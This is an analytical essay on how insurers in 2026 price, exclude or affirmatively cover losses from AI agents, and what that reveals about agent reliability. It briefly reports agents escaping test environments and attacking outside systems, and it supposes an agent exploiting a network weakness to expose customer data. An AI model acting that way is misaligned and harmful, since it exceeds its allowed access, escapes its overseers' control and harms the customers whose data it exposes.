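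An *exclusion* is a clause that removes a kind of loss from a policy, while *affirmative cover* explicitly insures against AI failures. Most older policies have neither, which insurers call silent cover. Whether a silent policy pays depends on how well its general wording fits the loss. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports an estimate by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents, that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may be in silent policies.

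### What each view predicts

If reliability gaps close smoothly, insurers will probably replace exclusions with priced cover as claims data accumulate, raise limits, and keep lowering the price per task. If a tail of failures persists, they will probably keep exclusions, low limits and conditions such as constant monitoring even with more data, because the data would show that large losses aren't becoming rarer.

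The arrival of priced cover is weak evidence on its own that agent mistakes are becoming rare, because insurers routinely cover things that keep going wrong. Cyber insurance began with narrow policies in the late 1990s. Insurers then excluded digital losses from their general policies, and specialist cover became mainstream after the large data breaches of 2013 to 2017, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The process took about 20 years, during which hacking continued but insurers learned what breaches cost.

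Comparing the prices of different layers of cover is more informative. Large companies often buy insurance in layers. For example, one insurer might pay the first $1 million of a loss and another the part between $10 million and $25 million. The price of the first layer depends mainly on common failures, while the price of the upper layer depends mainly on rare, severe ones. Both prices should fall at about the same pace if reliability gaps close smoothly, but if a tail of failures persists, the price of the first layer should fall a lot while the price of the upper layer hardly changes.

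### Exclusions in 2026

The most widely used exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk that drafts standard wording for US insurers. In January 2026 it released three optional clauses for general liability policies. The first removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising harms, such as defamation, arising from generative AI. The second removes only the advertising harms, and the third applies to products and completed work. The clauses define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including code, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from the Big "I", a trade association of independent insurance agents. That definition would include nearly every agent built on a language model.

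By April, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use these clauses or their own equivalents (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). Berkley also wrote a broader exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that this would let the insurer refuse to pay if a claimant merely alleged that AI was involved. An insurer could apply that clause even to an agent that fails once in a billion tasks, so the clause doesn't show how often agents fail.

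These exclusions matter less for agents than one might expect from their number. General liability insurance mostly pays for injuries, damaged property and harms such as defamation. An agent that sends $50,000 to the wrong shop causes none of these, so a general liability policy probably wouldn't pay even without the exclusions. Most mistakes by office agents are closer to what cyber insurance, professional liability insurance and technology errors-and-omissions (E&O) insurance cover. Technology E&O insurance pays when a supplier's faulty product or service costs its customers money.

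AI cover differs across these kinds of policy. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a guide for policyholders by the law firm Fenwick, describes cyber insurance as the most stable source of cover. Some E&O insurers have refused to cover AI outputs, while others have added explicit cover for named failures. The broadest exclusions are in policies that protect directors and employers from lawsuits. According to CSIS, ISO confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions specifically for agents.

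### Are exclusions spreading?

Sources disagree on how far exclusions have spread, mostly because they count different things. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) cites 2,369 exclusion records in force, and the later article puts them in 49 states. That is about 48 per state, and an insurer that files the same form in every state creates dozens of records. The count shows that many insurers may use an exclusion, but not how many customers have one.

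*Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that insurers have gone from "discussing to implementing" exclusions. But in July a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO exclusion clauses didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). AIG has said it has no current plans to use the exclusion it filed. In September most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

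Reported approval rates for AI exclusions differ. CSIS cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* gives an approval rate of just over 41% and a rejection rate below 1%, using figures from a firm that analyses filings. The two approval rates can be compatible if many filings were still under review, and in some states an insurer can use a form unless the regulator objects in time. The Big "I" also calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool", which an insurer may never use or may use only for its riskiest customers.

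Surveys of what policies cover disagree sharply. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where insurers had a public position, they promised cover in 53% of the combinations and excluded the threat in 20%. An analysis based on work by the broker Aon, which CSIS reproduces, compared 14 AI risks with eight ordinary kinds of corporate insurance and found nearly the opposite, with cover excluded in 80% of the combinations and available in 12%.

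Leung and colleagues included 14 specialist AI products and accepted insurers' marketing claims, so they treat their 53% as an upper bound. The Aon analysis covers the policies that most companies already hold. Neither weights policies by how many companies hold them. To settle the question, we would need the share of each quarter's renewed policies that contain an AI exclusion, which nobody publishes.

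About 40% of the generative AI exclusions that insurers filed between January and April were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only the part of a loss above an ordinary policy's limit. This is weak evidence for a persistent tail, because insurers that expected mostly small, frequent failures would have had less reason to start with these policies. But an insurer with no data would also protect its largest payouts first.

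### Cyber insurers reword their policies for agents

Cyber insurers have mostly clarified how their policies apply to agents rather than excluding agents from cover. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their wording after AI companies disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and attacked outside systems. QBE regards AI as a "risk amplifier" and still pays when an AI-related event leads to an ordinary cyber incident. Beazley says its customers want AI risks included in broad cyber policies and that it is developing new cover.

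Cyber insurance may not cover some agent mistakes because policies usually require a security event, such as a break-in. For example, a company might give an agent access to its network to repair weaknesses, and the agent might exploit one of them and expose customer data. The company would have lost data without a conventional hacker, and perhaps without any unauthorised access at the start. CSIS adds that coverage in such a case could depend on how the policy defines "user". If the definition includes only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover what an agent does.

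Usual security measures don't help much here either. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company assesses AI risks for insurers, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and found that a standard cyber control would have done nothing in 92% of them. A login check, for example, can confirm who is acting but not whether a refund approved by an authorised agent is correct. The 357 incidents include many kinds of AI harm besides agents' mistakes, and they come from public databases that don't record exposure.

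Some insurers are discussing narrower exclusions, one for losses when a single model fails at many organisations at once and another for losses when an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision. Some insurers may not regard the second kind of loss as a cyber event. Because the second exclusion targets ordinary unreliability, it would be more direct evidence for a persistent tail if insurers kept it after collecting data. For now, it could just as easily mean that they think another kind of policy should cover these losses.

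Brokers, who arrange insurance for companies, object to broad AI exclusions. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned in October that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). A colleague argued that where AI only changes an existing risk, nobody will be able to separate its part in a loss from the other causes. For example, if a clerk pays a forged invoice that an agent had summarised, the insurer and the customer could argue for years over whether the loss arose from AI. Doyle also said that there had been "very limited claim activity to date". Brokers earn money when companies buy cover, so they would probably object to exclusions even if agents were unreliable. Exclusions could therefore shrink in 2027 because brokers bargained well, even if agents had not become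 more reliable.

### Specialist cover

A small group of insurers offers policies that name AI failures. CSIS, Leung and colleagues and the Big "I" describe these terms:

| Insurer | What the policy pays for | Published limit per company | Condition or restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla | Underperformance, false outputs and regulatory violations | $25 million | – |
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents | $50 million | Linked to an audit against AIUC's own standard |
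| Munich Re (aiSure) | Performance below an agreed level | – | Insurer and customer agree on an accuracy or error rate for one use |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI outputs | – | At launch, not for companies that sell or customise AI models |
| AXA XL | Tampering with training data, some infringement and EU AI Act violations | – | Only for companies that build or run their own models |

Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026, and in June the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines. Both changes fit smooth closure, though a new market also grows because more investors put money into it. The conditions attached to coverage fit a persistent tail somewhat better, but these are also normal for a new risk. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, was central to its plan from the start. Harbor, a startup that raised $10 million in October,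 wants to monitor every agent a customer runs, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

Testudo said it would not require invasive audits. If other insurers follow because customers dislike monitoring, monitoring conditions could loosen without agents becoming more reliable. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover while asking little about customers' security. To use these conditions as an indicator, we would need to know whether insurers dropped them because claims had fallen.

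*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report AIUC wrote with researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere, argues that affirmative limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. We can check that forecast in 2030. But the report also finds that agents' abilities currently appear to be outpacing their reliability and that incidents are becoming more severe. As an insurance seller, AIUC would profit from a larger market but would also gain from making the risk sound worse, so it is hard to say which way its interests bias the forecast.

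### What suppliers promise

Companies that buy agents get little protection from their suppliers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event, and CSIS says Anthropic and other model developers offer comparable terms. A company that spends $60,000 a year on an agent could therefore recover at most $60,000, or 3% of its loss, if the agent sent $2 million to the wrong accounts. These contracts typically include no performance warranty either.

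The main exception is intellectual property. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to protect customers against infringement claims over their models' outputs. The promise doesn't cover injuries, discrimination, defamation, fraud, regulatory fines or harm from an agent's own actions. A supplier can reduce infringement risk for all its customers at once, for example by filtering outputs. It has much less control over what a customer lets an agent do, and a customer might supervise the agent less if it knew the supplier would pay.

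These caps are only weak evidence for either view, because software companies had similar caps long before agents existed and kept them as their products became dependable. A change in the terms would be more informative. If suppliers began covering agents' ordinary mistakes up to ten times the annual fee, they would be risking their own money on the failure rate, which they know better than anyone else.

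Some contracts already shift part of the risk of agent mistakes away from the customer. Under a performance guarantee such as those Munich Re insures, the supplier might promise that an agent will process 95% of 1,000 loan files correctly. If it gets only 93% right, the customer receives compensation for 20 files. But if it gets 96% right and one of its 40 errors costs $500,000, the customer receives nothing, because the agent met the promised average. Munich Re has offered this insurance, called aiSure, since 2018, so insurers could price guarantees of average accuracy well before today's agents existed. These guarantees are therefore good evidence about common failures but not about whether a tail of rare, expensive ones persists.

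Pay-per-result pricing has the same weakness. Intercom, a customer-service software company, launched its Fin agent in 2023 at 99 cents per resolved conversation. If an agent on similar terms gets 20 of 1,000 conversations wrong and each mistake costs the customer $100, the customer loses $2,000, while the supplier loses about $20 even if it gives up its fee on all 20. The supplier would have to pay for the consequences before we could learn much about rare failures from its prices.

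### Who the law holds responsible

In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's rules didn't allow that, so it refused to pay, and it argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, in an early ruling on liability for AI mistakes, a British Columbia tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. The case was about wrong information, but the same reasoning would make it hard for a company to blame its agent for a wrong refund.

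The United States has no federal law on who pays for agents' mistakes, so courts mostly apply older rules. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. A company may therefore have to honour a bad order that its agent placed.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are suing a supplier of hiring software over alleged discrimination. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* reports that the court allowed the case to proceed as a nationwide collective action in May 2025. The applicants never signed a contract with Workday, so a liability cap in a supplier's contract with an employer wouldn't limit what they could claim. The solar installer Wolf River Electric is suing Google for at least $110 million, alleging that Google's AI search summaries contained false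 statements about its business.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Courts can presume a defect when the technology makes it too difficult to prove. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, and suppliers can't exclude this liability in their contracts.

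Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for those kinds of harm. A family might have a case if an agent deleted its photographs, but a shop whose agent overpaid suppliers would still depend on its contract. Andrea Bertolini, a law professor quoted by CSIS, thinks the reform keeps the limits that made the old directive ineffective. The EU had also planned a separate law on AI liability, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

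A rise in European claims in 2027 or 2028 could come from a law that makes it easier to claim, even if agents fail less often. Insurers would raise prices in either case, because they pay for what courts award, so an agent's failure rate and the cost of insuring it can move in opposite directions for years.

### Missing data, shared models and price cycles

Insurers have too little data to tell which view is right, and much of what they have isn't about agent mistakes. CSIS gives a range of losses from $812, which Air Canada paid over a chatbot's mistake, to $1.5 billion, the size of Anthropic's copyright settlement. The range also includes $25 million that criminals took from the engineering firm Arup using faked video calls. Insurers who price from it will learn little about agents. The Casualty Actuarial Society adds that agents often leave little record of what they did and don't behave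 the same way each time, so an investigator may struggle to establish the cause of a loss.

Agents also change faster than claims settle. If a mistake in 2026 leads to a lawsuit in 2027 and a settlement in 2029, the insurer learns the full cost of the mistake years after its customer replaced the model. An insurer that sets prices from settled claims will charge for the old failure rate. Even if failure rates fell smoothly, halving every six months, a three-year delay would make the agent look 64 times less reliable than it is.

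When many customers' agents run on the same model, insurers can be cautious even if each agent is reliable enough to insure on its own. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss every year. It expects to pay $10 million a year, and if the losses are independent, it will rarely pay more than $20 million. Now suppose the losses all come from one defect that affects every customer at the same time, on average once a century. The expected cost is still $10 million a year, but in the bad year the insurer owes $1 billion. It might refuse the business or set very low coverage limits, even though each customer's risk hasn't changed.

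Kevin Kalinich of Aon calls a failure that hits many customers at once "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk", and Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers it. One mistake can also cause many losses within a single company. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted AI inspection system that approves a whole run of faulty goods, leading to thousands of identical claims. An exclusion for failures across many customers is therefore weak evidence of a persistent tail in any one customer's work. It is still some evidence, because better average performance may not prevent a severe, once-a-century defect that affects everybody.

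Insurance also gets cheaper and broader when investors have plenty of money to put into it, and more expensive after large losses. The Big "I" described a softening market in 2026, in which insurers were adding cover to several kinds of commercial policy while excluding AI from others. If AI cover gets 30% cheaper while comparable E&O cover gets 20% cheaper, AI cover that cost $1 now costs 70 cents, when it would have cost 80 cents without any change specific to AI. Only that difference, about 12%, might reflect better agents.

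AI developers' own insurance limits are an even poorer guide. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of coverage in 2025, far less than the lawsuits against it could cost. Many of those lawsuits concern copyright, so it would be underinsured even if its agents never made a mistake.

### What a mature claims record looks like

Driverless cars show what evidence insurers would need for agents. In 2024 the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with a human-driver baseline of more than 500,000 claims. Waymo's cars had nine property-damage claims, 88% fewer than the roughly 78 expected from human drivers, and two injury claims, 92% fewer than the roughly 26 expected. With only two injury claims, the true reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from about 72% to 99%.

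No insurer has published a comparison like this for agents. It would be easiest in work where insurers already know how often people make expensive mistakes, such as bookkeeping. An E&O insurer could compare claims per million transactions for bookkeepers and agents if customers reported how many transactions each had handled.

### What to look for by the end of 2028

Insurance needs a later date than the other indicators because claims arrive slowly. For AIUC's forecast to hold, the largest published limit must grow from $50 million to $1 billion by the end of 2030. At a steady rate, that means roughly doubling every year and reaching about $220 million by the end of 2028.

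Insurance terms would be evidence that reliability gaps are closing smoothly if they met three conditions by December 2028. At least two insurers would offer $200 million or more in cover for one company's agent mistakes without requiring a person to approve large transactions. The premium per task for the same kind of work would have fallen by at least half since the end of 2027, after adjusting for changes in ordinary errors and omissions (E&O) prices. Cover for losses above $10 million would have become cheaper almost as fast as cover for the first $1 million.

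A persistent tail of failures would look more likely if the largest coverage limits were still $75 million or less and insurers still excluded expensive decisions by agents working as designed. The clearest sign would be the price of cover for the first $1 million falling by half while the price of cover above $10 million fell by no more than 20%. Either set of terms should count as strong evidence only if insurers had paid at least 100 claims for agents' mistakes by then, and if the low limits applied to losses at a single customer.
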